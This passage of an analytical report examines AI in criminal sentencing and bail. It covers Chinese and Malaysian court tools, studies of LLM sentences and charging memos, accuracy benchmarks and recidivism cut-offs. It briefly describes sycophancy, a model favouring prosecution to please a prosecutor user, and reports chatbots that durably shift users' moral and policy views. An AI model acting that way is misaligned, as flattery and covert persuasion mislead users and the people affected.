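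A scale of months also leaves out the conditions of confinement. A year in solitary confinement and a year in an open prison with weekend leave both count as 12 months.

### Tools in Chinese and Malaysian courts

Chinese courts have gone further than most in using such software. In January 2018 the Supreme People's Court launched a system that finds earlier judgments in similar cases, and since July 2020 the court has required judges to search for similar cases in certain kinds of proceedings. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, describe how the national Same Type Case Reference system has grown to find similar cases, analyse them and draft judgments. They attribute the rapid adoption to China's ambitions in AI, huge caseloads, and a wish to standardise decisions and make the courts more legitimate.

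A deviation warning system goes further than a search tool. It compares the judge's draft sentence with those in similar cases and raises an alert if the draft differs too much. Courts in Jiangsu province, among others, began trying such systems in the late 2010s, and some versions could also alert the judge's superiors.

A judge might want to give two years for a theft that usually gets three or four. If the software alerts her that two years is unusually low, she can either raise the sentence to three or keep it at two and explain why. The software only predicts sentences, but the alert gives her a reason to follow the norm even if she thinks it too harsh. The same alert would protect the defendant from a colleague who wanted to give him six years. In both cases, an adjusted sentence joins the records that later models learn from.

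In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that AI may assist judges but not decide for them, and that judges remain responsible for the outcome. Chen and colleagues report that tools for predicting the charge and the applicable law already help judges in practice, but they don't think sentence prediction is good enough yet to do the same. It's unclear how many Chinese courts still use deviation warnings, or how often a judge changes a sentence because of one.

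In February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began testing a tool that recommended sentences for drug possession and rape. A company owned by the Sarawak government built it from local cases decided between 2014 and 2019. Magistrates saw the recommendation and could depart from it. Malaysia later extended the test to courts on the peninsula. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi, who study whether people would fear punishment by an AI judge more or less than by a human one, mention the Malaysian tests, citing a source from 2022. No public evaluation of how the tool affected sentences seems to exist, and the tool's current status is uncertain.

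Five years of cases from two states is also a small basis for a recommendation. If only a few of the rape cases resembled the one before the court, the "usual" sentence could mostly reflect the habits of two or three judges.

### The two Haifa studies

Two 2026 studies from the University of Haifa in Israel tested general-purpose language models that had not been specially trained to predict criminal sentences.

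*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which Gazal (2026) presented in Hamburg in May, compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges gave the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models received three kinds of prompt: one without examples ("zero-shot"), one with a few worked examples ("few-shot"), and one with an instruction to reason step by step ("chain-of-thought").

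The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Gazal acknowledged that nobody knows the correct sentence, and measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. All the models deviated less from this average than the judges did. Gazal concluded that properly prompted language models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can pass this test fairly easily. The four judges who gave 4, 6, 8 and 14 years deviate from their mean of 8 by 3 years on average. A model could beat that by always giving 5½ years, or always giving 10½, since both are only 2½ years from the mean. A few-shot prompt may make the test easier still if the worked examples show what judges gave in other cases. The result shows that the models' sentences were not wildly out of line with the judges', but it covers only two cases and is weak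 evidence about burglary, fraud or drug offences.

The second study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), was a pilot that used real cases instead of fictional ones. It found a "strong correlation" between the models' predictions and the sentences that courts gave. The models gave similar answers when the researchers repeated a case, and different models' answers mostly agreed.

A correlation alone would be weak evidence that the models had the right level of severity. It measures how closely longer predictions go with longer court sentences, and a model that always gave twice the court's term would have a perfect correlation of 1. But the study also found that the models' sentences were about as severe as the courts', so the models got both the ranking and the general level about right.

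The study is small and its models are old. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the data file, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, in October 2024, so none of the models is newer than that. The file is only 4.4 kilobytes, which suggests dozens of cases rather than thousands. A related Haifa study, *AI in terrorism sentencing*, also found that AI predictions were close to the real sentences Israeli civilian and military courts gave for attempted murder, but that the AI had trouble with the details of each case.

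Hu and colleagues found a much worse match in China. Their models missed the real sentence by about 65 months on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. They conclude that the models were generally several times harsher than the courts. Some predictions must have been far too harsh, because a prediction that is too low can't be off by more than 100%. But short sentences can inflate the average percentage error. If a court gives three months and a model gives two years, the error is 700%.

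The Haifa pilot and the Chinese study used different laws, crimes and prompts, and Hu and colleagues mostly tested small or mid-sized models that did not reason at length before answering. Neither study shows that language models in general match or exceed the courts.

### An error that every judge shares

The first Haifa study defines accuracy as closeness to the judges' average, while the second uses what courts did as its benchmark. Neither measure can show whether the judges as a group are too harsh.

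In the example of the four judges, the mean sentence is 8 years and the average deviation from it is 3. A model that always gives 8 years deviates by 0, so it is perfect by this measure. If every judge had given twice as much (8, 12, 16 and 28 years), the mean would be 16, and a model retrained on these sentences would give 16 and again deviate by 0. The judges' average deviation would rise to 6, so the model's advantage over them would double, while the typical defendant would spend eight more years in prison. The accuracy measure that Jin and colleagues use would not reflect this increase either, because doubling both the real and the predicted terms leaves every relative error unchanged.

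A language model that nobody retrains is a slightly different case. If the judges doubled their sentences and the model still gave 8 years, the test would show the difference but count it as the model's mistake. The model would score worse even if the judges were too harsh and its own sentence was about right.

Gazal defends the benchmark by arguing that a model that beats the judges even by this minimal standard is "closer to any plausible ground truth". The argument has some merit, because when some judges are too harsh and others too lenient, their errors partly cancel out in the average. If the right sentence in the example is 7 years, the four judges are wrong by 3, 1, 1 and 7 years, an average of 3, while a model that gives 8 years is wrong by only 1.

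The advantage disappears when all the errors are in the same direction. Suppose that 4 years was right, so one judge was correct and the other three were too harsh. The judges are wrong by 0, 2, 4 and 10 years, an average of 4. A model that gives 8 is also wrong by 4, so it is no better than the average judge. A model that gives 9 is wrong by 5, which is worse, although it is only one year from the judges' mean and would easily beat them in the Haifa test. Four years is a plausible answer, because one of the judges gave it. So the claim doesn't hold in general, and it fails when judges err toward harshness, as critics of long sentences say they do.

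Victoria University of Wellington's *Could AI play a role in the justice system* (2022) explains machine learning with an algorithm that learns to predict house prices from a database of houses on Trade Me, a New Zealand sales website. In a housing bubble, such an algorithm could predict prices very accurately even though every house was overpriced. Its predictions would help someone who wants to sell a house next week, but they wouldn't show whether houses are worth the money.

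Even tools meant to protect defendants can miss sentences that are usual but too harsh. Government Technology's *Criminal justice algorithm predicts risk of biased sentencing* describes a tool that researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and several partners created for US district courts. It uses details that should be irrelevant, such as the race and gender of the judge and the defendant, to predict the risk of an unusually long sentence. This could help a defendant who faces 15 years where others get 8, but if 8 years were already far too long, the tool would not detect that because 8 years would still be the usual sentence.

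Shared errors can also affect who gets the longer sentence. Hu and colleagues changed legally irrelevant facts, such as the defendant's gender, in 1,100 Chinese judgments and checked whether the models' sentences changed. The biases they found mostly resembled those that earlier research had found in real courts. For example, when a defendant's household registration made a difference, models tended to be harsher on those registered as rural. The models that predicted real sentences more accurately were also more biased. This is only a correlation across a small number of models, but it is what one would expect if a court's prejudices help determine the sentences the models learn to predict.

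The legal scholar Vincent Chiao thinks critics should compare AI with the judges we have now, not with an ideal that no court has ever reached. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that incremental improvements are welcome, but that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing which ideal it is meant to bring us closer to. This seems right. A model that always gives 8 years is clearly better than four judges who range from 4 to 14 if the ideal is equal treatment. But if the ideal is that nobody should spend longer in prison than he deserves, we can't say whether the model is better until we know what he deserves.

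### Why consistency still matters

Defenders of sentence predictors can accept all this and still have a good argument. Suppose two men commit the same crime in the same way, but one gets 4 years and the other gets 14, only because they had different judges. The second man has a serious complaint, and he doesn't need a theory of the correct sentence to make it, because at least one of the two sentences must be badly wrong.

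Differences between judges can be large. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) examined asylum decisions in US immigration courts. Among the 20 New York judges with the most cases, three granted asylum at least 22% less often than the court as a whole, and four granted it at least 22% more often. In one Los Angeles court, none of the 20 busiest judges differed from the court's overall rate by as much as 10%. Judges may receive somewhat different cases, and asylum decisions are different from sentencing. Still, the same national law applies in both cities, so the spread in New York seems avoidable.

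Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments and found that the models' decisions varied far less than the humans'. They consider this consistency generally a virtue, though one with drawbacks.

Greater equality can make some people worse off. If all four defendants in the example get 8 years, the total time served stays at 32 years, but one defendant serves four years more than he would have and another serves two years more. That may be acceptable if 8 is about right. If 4 was right, the model has doubled the one just sentence for the sake of equality. A legislature could get the same consistency by choosing 4 years, or 14, and asking judges to stay close to it. Consistency is therefore a good reason to reduce the spread between judges, but not a reason to prefer their present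 average to any other number.

A model that gives nearly the same sentence each time it sees a case can still fail to treat like cases alike. In the Chinese study, changing a legally irrelevant fact altered the models' sentences in more than 15% of the judgments on average, even at the setting that makes their answers least random. The level of the court that heard the case was one of the facts with the most widespread effects.

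## What general-purpose language models recommend and say about punishment

A prosecutor can paste a police report into GPT, Claude or Gemini and ask whether to file charges, although the companies behind these language models did not set out to predict criminal sentences. The answer may lean towards severity even though nobody chose this. If the prosecutor then asks the same model about the death penalty, its answer may sound much more lenient.

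### Where a leaning can come from

A language model learns in two phases, as Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of attempts to give these models psychological tests. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Both phases, as well as the prompt, can affect what the model recommends about punishment.

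If most writing about crime ends in punishment, a model that continues such writing will often end in punishment too. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) gives several reasons to expect American writing about crime to follow this pattern. Indictments assert that the defendant committed the crime. Police reports and press releases describe events as the police saw them, and reporters build articles on them, while defence lawyers usually try to keep their clients out of the news. More than 90% of convictions come from guilty pleas, so there is often no trial to put the defence's account on record. A case that a prosecutor drops produces fewer documents than one that ends in a conviction. This is plausible, but Pulvino and colleagues inferred it from how the legal system works, without examining any model's training text.

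The figures are starker in China, where the acquittal rate in public prosecutions has stayed below 0.1% since 2010 and prosecutors publish their decisions not to prosecute far less often than their indictments, according to Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*. A model trained on published Chinese cases would therefore have almost no examples of people going free. Case files from acquittals may not help much either. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that case narratives lean towards guilt even when the court acquitted, and found that earlier prediction systems had a strong tendency to convict defendants whom real courts had acquitted.

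Post-training could make a model more lenient or more punitive. Raters may prefer humane answers, which would push the model toward leniency. But training on ratings also encourages sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, and a sycophantic model might recommend prosecution when the user is a prosecutor.

Rewarding a model during training can also change how lenient it is without improving its judgment. Lu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by rewarding it whenever its decision matched the real prosecutor's. In one version, the prosecutor had considered the suspect guilty but waived punishment in 55% of the training cases. This training made the model far more lenient but worse at telling who qualified for leniency. In a separate test, it found 95% of the cases in which punishment had been waived this way, up from 16% before training, but only 14% of the cases it put in this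 category belonged there, down from 37%.

The role assigned in the prompt also matters. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 leading models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. The political ideology assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict. Emotional appeals from the defendant could backfire, as they sometimes do with human jurors. A model may therefore not have a single level of severity across all roles.

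### Twenty police reports and 140,000 memos

Companies already sell software that drafts charges for prosecutors, and many of these products rely on general-purpose language models. Pulvino and colleagues tested whether a model would treat Black and White suspects differently when drafting charges. They obtained real police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City and picked 20 at random. Each described an arrest for a common, generally nonviolent offence such as shoplifting or drug possession.

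The researchers made 30 copies of each report, half with names common among Black men and half with names common among White men. They also added a legal flaw to a second version of each report. In eight reports the flaw was minor, such as a small inconsistency. In four it was moderate and cast doubt on some of the evidence. In the other eight it was severe enough to undermine the whole case, for example because the police had arrested the wrong person.

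The model then wrote 30 memos on every copy for each of four prompts. Two prompts came from a prosecutor and two from a defence lawyer, with one short and one detailed prompt for each role. This produced more than 140,000 memos, each with a score out of 100 for how strongly the case called for charges. A score above 50 favoured filing them.

The effects that Pulvino and colleagues estimated add up to roughly these average scores:

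| Prompt | No planted flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, for the defence | 74 | 39 |
| Detailed, for the prosecution | 80 | 49 |
| Short, for the defence | 85 | 70 |
| Short, for the prosecution | 88 | 60 |

Race changed the score by less than half a point. The model favoured filing charges under every prompt. With the detailed defence prompt, a minor or moderate flaw lowered the score by only about 4 to 6 points, and a severe flaw lowered it by 35. With the short prompts, the average score still favoured filing charges even when the flaw was severe.

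The case of a high school student caught with a marijuana vape received an average score of 68.5, and that of someone accused of shoplifting $13 worth of goods received 70.9. In another report, the police stopped a person only for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, which the US Constitution protects, and then found one or two grams of crack cocaine. The model did not address the unlawful stop and cited the seriousness of the offence. Memos that mentioned a legal problem had a lower average score, about 45, but 36% of them still recommended prosecution.

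Pulvino and colleagues wrote the defence prompts to find out what a defence lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do, so the high scores from those prompts are partly predictions. The prosecutor prompts asked for a recommendation, which makes their scores better evidence of the norm the model applied.

It is also hard to say how high a score is too high, because no human prosecutors assessed the same 20 reports. Many American prosecutors' offices now dismiss minor cases or use diversion, which sends the suspect to a programme such as treatment instead of through an ordinary prosecution. Others charge every legally sound case. The short prosecutor prompt may also have raised the scores, because it offered a choice between charging and dismissing without mentioning diversion. The experiment's most convincing results are those for severe flaws, because hardly any prosecutor would defend charging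 someone the police had misidentified.

Scores were about 16 points lower when the memo used words about rehabilitation, such as "treatment", "counseling" or "second chance". Words about public safety or blame made no significant difference. The prompts asked for the memo before the score, so one explanation is that discussing treatment in the memo made a model more likely to generate a low score afterward.

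Part of this link was built in, however, because "diversion" was on the list of rehabilitation words and the detailed prosecutor prompt included an instruction to score a case below 50 if the memo recommended diversion. A memo recommending diversion would therefore count as rehabilitative and get a low score. The link suggests that the scores matched the memos' reasoning, but it doesn't show that asking a model to consider rehabilitation would make it more lenient. Adding that request to a random half of the prompts would test this.

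All the memos came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced many times. The experiment shows that a popular model could lean heavily towards charges, even though the researchers were looking for a different bias, but it provides little evidence of how current models would handle the same reports.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a current model. In the closest work, Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 real decisions by Chinese prosecutors, covering 190 charges. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from the first half of 2026 or shortly before.

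For each case, the model had to choose between prosecuting, dropping the case for lack of evidence, dropping it because the law excluded liability (for example, in self-defence), and waiving punishment for a guilty suspect. The last option depends most on discretion, and the models scored lowest on it. Lu and colleagues used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases of a given type or wrongly assigns other cases to it. The average F1 was 0.90 for prosecution and 0.39 for waived punishment, where the best model reached 0.58. Most cases in the collection were prosecutions, however, which makes a high score on them easier to get.

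These scores don't show directly whether the mistakes were harsh or lenient. But Lu and colleagues also tested five of the models on 100 cases, 25 with each outcome, and those results are enough to calculate the rate of each kind of mistake. With the standard prompt, each model wrongly chose prosecution in roughly 20 to 25% of the cases that prosecutors had dropped or waived. The models wrongly let off between about 1% and 18% of the suspects whom prosecutors had charged.

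The newer models also leaned moderately towards prosecution on this sample, although the DeepSeek and Qwen models erred more often towards leniency at some reasoning-length settings. The sample includes only 25 prosecuted cases, and it measures agreement with Chinese prosecutors, who may themselves be too harsh. In the Haifa comparisons with judges, language models sentenced about as severely as the courts.

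*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers less direct evidence from a laboratory game. It compared 4,068 simulated players, run on four language models, with 1,017 people. Each player watched someone divide 30 points with another person and could give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The models punished more often than the people did. People punished more as the split became more unfair, while the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14. In a follow-up, players who had to report their emotions punished more.

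The game is weak evidence about criminal justice, because taking away points is very different from sending someone to prison, and even the newest of the four models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025. It does suggest that asking a question just before a decision can make the decision harsher, which matters for anyone designing a form or a prompt for a court.

### What models say when someone asks their opinion

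Researchers often measure a model's political opinions with the Political Compass Test. Respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements, and the test places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Some statements concern punishment, including whether the death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes and whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation.

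In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 12 models, the newest being GPT-5.2. The models mostly scored as left-libertarian, as commercial models often had in earlier studies. People with such views tend to oppose the death penalty and favour rehabilitation. But the scores combine all 62 answers, so a model could score as left-libertarian because of its answers on taxes and religion and still favour executions. The overall result is therefore only weak evidence of models' stated opinions on punishment.

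The coordinates also shifted when Yuan and colleagues gave the models moral profiles. On a social axis from −10 to 10, models with a profile that valued authority scored on average 6.8 points more authoritarian than the same models with a profile that rejected it. The difference grew to 9.3 points when the models had to choose answers that would appeal to a voter with the given profile.

Psychological tests rely on the test-taker having fairly stable traits. Someone who opposes the death penalty on Monday will usually oppose it on Friday, even if the question is worded a little differently. A language model calculates its answer from the whole prompt, so changing a death penalty question from "Should the state kill prisoners?" to "Do the worst murderers deserve to die?" changes the calculation. This can change the answer when agreement and disagreement are almost equally likely. Many models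 also generate their words partly at random, and the questionnaire may have been in their training text.

Yuan and colleagues mention two further problems. The test has no neutral option, so a model has to take a side even when it would more typically give a balanced answer. Training on human ratings may also favour answers that sound socially acceptable. A mild answer about rehabilitation could therefore reflect what raters liked to read and might have no influence on a charging memo.

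A model can nevertheless express lenient opinions and recommend prosecution without contradicting itself, just as a judge can impose a sentence that she thinks unjust. When a prompt contains a police report, a criminal code and a request for a prosecution memo, the model's task is to apply the law as it stands, and newer models can do so very strictly. In the experiments on law and justice in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every decision.

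A less comforting explanation is that a model's opinions about punishment have little to do with its recommendations, which are what matter to the defendant. Developers probably pay close attention to how their models answer poll-like questions about the death penalty, but they are unlikely to have checked many memos about shoplifting in Seattle. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to ask one model for both its decision and its opinion on the same case. The two studies cannot settle this because Pulvino and colleagues collected recommendations, while Yuan and colleagues collected opinions from different models.

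### Talking to a model can change people's moral views

Even a model that only discusses ethics might influence punishment by changing the moral views of the people it talks to. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, and the other from utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the best overall outcome.

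In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots. Half of the dilemmas described a harmful act that would serve a greater good, and half described a similar act with a less favourable outcome. Comparing each person's answers to the two sets gave separate scores for rule-based and utilitarian leanings. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based score by about one standard deviation, and roughly 70% of the increase remained two weeks later. The utilitarian chatbot had a similar effect on the utilitarian score, and slightly more of that effect lasted.

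A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group that worked through the dilemmas alone. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 policies that their local government was supposedly considering, none of which the chatbots had discussed. One would let judges impose the death penalty for the most severe crimes under strict legal conditions.

The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based leanings, which lowered their intention to vote for the death penalty by an estimated 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. Their agreement with the policy fell by 0.20 points, which was not statistically significant. The utilitarian chatbot did not significantly change people's views on any of the policies through their utilitarian leanings.

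The same chatbot also lowered voting intentions for abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination and the other seven policies, so the death penalty result doesn't show that rule-based ethics made people merciful. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because people who worry about breaking moral rules may avoid responsibility for any change that could do wrong. Every policy in the experiment was new. In a vote on abolishing an existing death penalty, the same caution might help to keep it. Some famous believers in rule-based ethics have also defended execution, including Immanuel Kant, who thought that justice required the death of murderers.

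The effect on voting is less certain than the effect on moral leanings. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot but couldn't randomly assign their moral leanings, so the claim that the leaning caused the change in votes depends on statistical assumptions. They also measured policy views only once, right after the conversations. The participants were paid online volunteers. An experienced judge may be harder to persuade, but might also discuss many more than 20 cases with a model.

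### A direct test for each practice

Direct tests of what language models recommend on pretrial detention are hard to find. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) comes close. It tested how well models that can process images predicted bail decisions from a picture of the accused and the case report, but it did not test whether the models would order detention themselves. Steging and Zbiegień relay a warning that automated bail systems can look more scientific than they are and so make preventive detention seem normal. There seems to be no known comparable test on solitary confinement.

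A better test would put the same case to a model in three ways for each practice:

| | Pretrial detention | Long sentence | Solitary confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | A man charged with burglary once missed a court date and cannot raise $500 bail | A man of 22 with one earlier conviction robbed a shop at gunpoint | A prisoner punched an officer |
| "What would happen?" | Will the court detain him until trial? | How many years will he get? | How many days of isolation will he get? |
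| "Decide" | You are the judge. Do you release him? | You are the judge. How many years do you give? | You run the prison. How many days, if any? |
| "Is this right?" | Would it be right to detain him? | What sentence would be just? | How many days, if any, would be right? |

Suppose a model predicts 30 days of isolation for a prisoner, imposes 25 when it runs the prison, and says that 3 days would be right. It would be applying a norm it does not endorse.

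Each question needs a fresh conversation, because a model that has just called isolation cruel may avoid imposing it only to stay consistent. The prompt should state the range of responses the law allows, since a harsh answer might otherwise only reflect a belief that the law requires it. Every case should include the milder options that officials actually have, such as supervised release or moving the prisoner to another wing.

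Questions put to models need varied wording, especially about solitary confinement, because the answers might depend more on the name than on the practice. For example, a model might readily approve 30 days in a "management unit" but refuse 30 days alone in a cell for 23 hours a day.

Researchers should also set each case in several countries, such as Norway, the United States and China, and include a version that names no country. The model's predictions should change from country to country because courts and prisons differ. If its answers about what is right change just as much, it may be treating whatever is usual locally as just. The version that names no country would show which norm the model applies by default.

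Judges and prison staff should answer the same questions as the model, so that its decisions can be compared with a human standard. Court files can show how well the model predicted bail decisions and sentences, but public records on isolation are probably too incomplete for the same check.

The test would be affordable. With ten cases for each practice, three questions, five countries, five wordings and twenty repeats, each model would answer 45,000 prompts, about a third of the number Pulvino and colleagues put to GPT-3.5.

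## How recidivism tools weigh future crime against time in custody

Suppose a recidivism tool gives a defendant a 20% chance of rearrest before his trial. The court could text him reminders of his court dates, order him to report to an officer every week, or keep him in jail. Only jail would incapacitate him, and the decision to use it has to come from a judge or a rule. A good decision requires comparing the crime that custody would prevent with the harm it would do, and the score covers only the risk of crime.

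### Selective incapacitation

Statistical forecasts have informed parole decisions since the 1920s, according to *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020). Selective incapacitation goes further by giving long terms to the people who would commit the most crimes if free and short terms to the rest, so that a limited number of prison beds prevents as much crime as possible. *Selective Incapacitation* (Greenwood and Abrahamse, 1982), a report for the American research institute RAND, presents the best-known form of the idea.

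A 1977 survey asked 2,100 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas how many crimes they had been committing before their arrest. The answers varied widely. Among men who admitted to robberies, half had committed fewer than 5 a year, but a tenth had committed more than 87. On these figures, locking up one of the most active robbers for a year prevents more robberies than locking up 18 from the bottom half.

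In their basic model, if an offender commits λ crimes a year when free and serves an average of c years for each crime, custody reduces his crimes to 1/(1 + λc) of what they would otherwise be. The value of c is small because most crimes go unpunished. With a 3% chance of conviction for each crime, a 50% chance of imprisonment after conviction and an average stay of two years, c is 0.03 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.03 years, or about 11 days. Custody would then reduce crimes by 23% for a man who commits 10 a year when free and by 60% for one who commits 50.

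Courts don't know how many crimes an offender really commits, so Greenwood and Abrahamse built a scale from facts that a court could find out. A convicted robber or burglar got a point for each of these that applied to him:

- an earlier conviction for the same crime
- a conviction before the age of 16
- time in a state or federal juvenile institution
- use of heroin or barbiturates in the past two years
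- use of heroin or barbiturates as a juvenile
- more than half of the past two years in custody
- less than half of the past two years in work

A man who scored four points or more on the scale counted as a predicted high-rate offender. The scale placed 51% of 781 men in the correct one of three groups. Their actual sentences, treated as predictions, would have placed 42% correctly. About half of the men with four points or more were high-rate offenders, and about one in seven were low-rate.

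For California, Greenwood and Abrahamse calculated that longer terms for high-rate robbers and shorter terms for the others could cut robberies by 15% with 5% fewer robbers in prison. Lengthening all terms equally would require 25% more prisoners for the same reduction. In Texas, where inmates reported far fewer crimes, a 10% cut in robberies would have required 30% more prisoners. These estimates rest on inmates' self-reports, and the scale for identifying high-rate robbers had been tested only on the men whose answers were used to build it. *Predicting the Career Criminal* noted that no large-scale replication had yet supported the proposal.

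Retributivists can also object that two men who commit the same robbery would serve different terms because one of them had been out of work. Greenwood and Abrahamse partly accepted this objection. They thought desert should be the main basis of a sentence and incapacitation a secondary one.

Greenwood and Abrahamse's model also assumes that prison does not change how likely a man is to offend after release, though they asked other researchers to test this. The model does not count the harm that prison does to him, and its only limit on confinement is the number of beds.

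Greene and colleagues say that modern risk algorithms carry out selective incapacitation. The description is fair when an official uses a high score as a reason to hold someone. It fits less well when a court uses a low score as a reason to release a defendant who would otherwise have stayed in jail because he was poor. Many American bail reformers wanted the tools for this purpose.

### What a cut-off implies about the harm of custody

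Suppose a judge has to decide whether to hold a defendant until trial. Let *p* be the chance that he commits an offence if released, and *L* the harm the offence would do. Let *D* be the harm custody does to him, and *k* the amount by which custody raises his chance of offending after he gets out.

If the judge releases him, the expected harm is *pL*. If she holds him, he suffers *D*, and the expected harm from his later offending rises by *kL*. Custody therefore does more good than harm only if *pL* is greater than *D* + *kL*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule:

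hold the person only if *p* > *D*/*L* + *k*

For example, if an offence does 100 units of harm, custody does 20, and custody raises the chance of later offending by 5 percentage points, the cut-off is 20/100 + 0.05 = 0.25. The judge should then hold only defendants with more than a 25% chance of offending.

Now suppose a court uses a cut-off of 0.15 instead. If *L* and *k* are unchanged, *D*/*L* must be 0.10, so the court is treating the harm to the defendant as 10 units, half its real value. A man with a 20% chance of offending would go to jail under this cut-off, even though releasing him would do 20 units of expected harm and holding him would do 25.

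| What the court counts | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| All of *D*, and *k* | 0.25 |
| All of *D*, but not *k* | 0.20 |
| Half of *D*, and *k* | 0.15 |
| Only *k* | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0 |

A rule with neither term justifies holding anyone who poses any risk, which includes practically everyone. No court goes that far, partly because jails fill up. But if the number of cells determines the cut-off, the weight given to a defendant's liberty depends on how many cells the county built.

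A court can set a low cut-off without undervaluing liberty. In the example, a cut-off of 0.15 would be right if the offence did 200 units of harm, or if custody made people 5 points *less* likely to offend later. The court should be able to say which of these it believes.

Researchers who study risk scores already use a version of this rule. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) sets the cut-off at the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. If preventing the crime is worth twice the cost of detention, then under this rule courts should hold people with at least a 50% chance of committing it. This version includes *D* but has no separate term for *k*. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) also treats the cost of detention as the same for every defendant and leaves out long-term effects, and it acknowledges both simplifications.

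Designers can also make a tool account for the harm of custody. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) trains a model that gives different mistakes different weights, which include the harm of detention to the detainee, the family and the employer.

The rule is still too simple in one respect, because it compares jail with unsupervised release. If weekly supervision would reduce a defendant's risk from 30% to 10%, jail would reduce it by only a further 10 percentage points. The *p* in the rule should then be 0.10 instead of 0.30, which puts the defendant well below the 0.25 cut-off.

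### People in jail have no outcome to learn from

A court needs an estimate of *p* to use the rule, but the records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released. In the Pennsylvania data that Steging and Zbiegień used, only 0.01% of defendants who had been denied bail failed to appear in court, usually because of an extreme event such as an escape or a death.

In one method, the researchers assume that all detained defendants would have come to court if released, and in another, that none would. Scores based on the second assumption may lead judges to detain more people with similar profiles, and those cases will seem to confirm the scores when the next model is trained.

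Steging and Zbiegień also tried three less extreme methods. The first drops detained defendants from the data. The second also keeps only released defendants but gives more weight to those who resemble detained ones. If only one in four people with a certain profile has a known outcome, that person counts four times. The third gives each detained defendant the typical outcome of the 52 most similar released defendants.

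All three methods fail if judges relied on information that isn't in the file. For example, two men might look identical in the data even though one told the judge he would never come back. The weighting method, which is supposed to correct the bias from dropping people, produced almost the same predictions as dropping them.

The models weren't very accurate. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, they scored about 10 or 11 for defendants with known outcomes. They also predicted only missed court dates, which usually do much less harm than a violent crime, so the cut-off should be higher.

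Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the two extreme assumptions as lower and upper bounds, which seems sensible. If a defendant's risk is 10% on one assumption and 40% on the other, and the cut-off for detention is 25%, a court can't tell from the data whether to hold him. A defendant would also struggle to challenge an invented outcome, because he can't prove that he would have come to court.

### Rearrest is not the same as crime

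Released defendants do have a recorded outcome, but it is usually whether they were arrested again, and police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 released defendants, 100 of whom commit a new offence. Police might catch 40 of those offenders in the heavily policed district and 20 in the other. A tool trained on rearrest would then rate people in the first district as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

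The label also makes everyone look safer than they are. In this example the true rate of offending is 10%, but the tool would learn a rate of 4% for one district and 2% for the other. Critics of detention, who often quote low rearrest rates, should allow for the crimes that police never solve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that predict missed court dates, because courts record these absences regardless of how many police officers a district has.

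Policing affects the facts that go into a score as well as the label. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. On average, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as White defendants. Among people whom police did not rearrest for violence, COMPAS had rated 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of White defendants high-risk.

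Pollanen argues that a tool that counts risk factors can amplify a difference in policing. In one of his calculations, two groups commit violence at the same rate of 3%, but heavier policing gives the nonviolent members of one group more entries on their records. The tool's flags are then correct for 64% of the people flagged in the lightly policed group and 11% of those flagged in the heavily policed group. These inputs are hypothetical, and the Florida figures don't show how much of the gap there was due to policing rather than to differences in behaviour.

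### The New York bail study

The strongest evidence for using algorithms at bail hearings comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and asked what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release.

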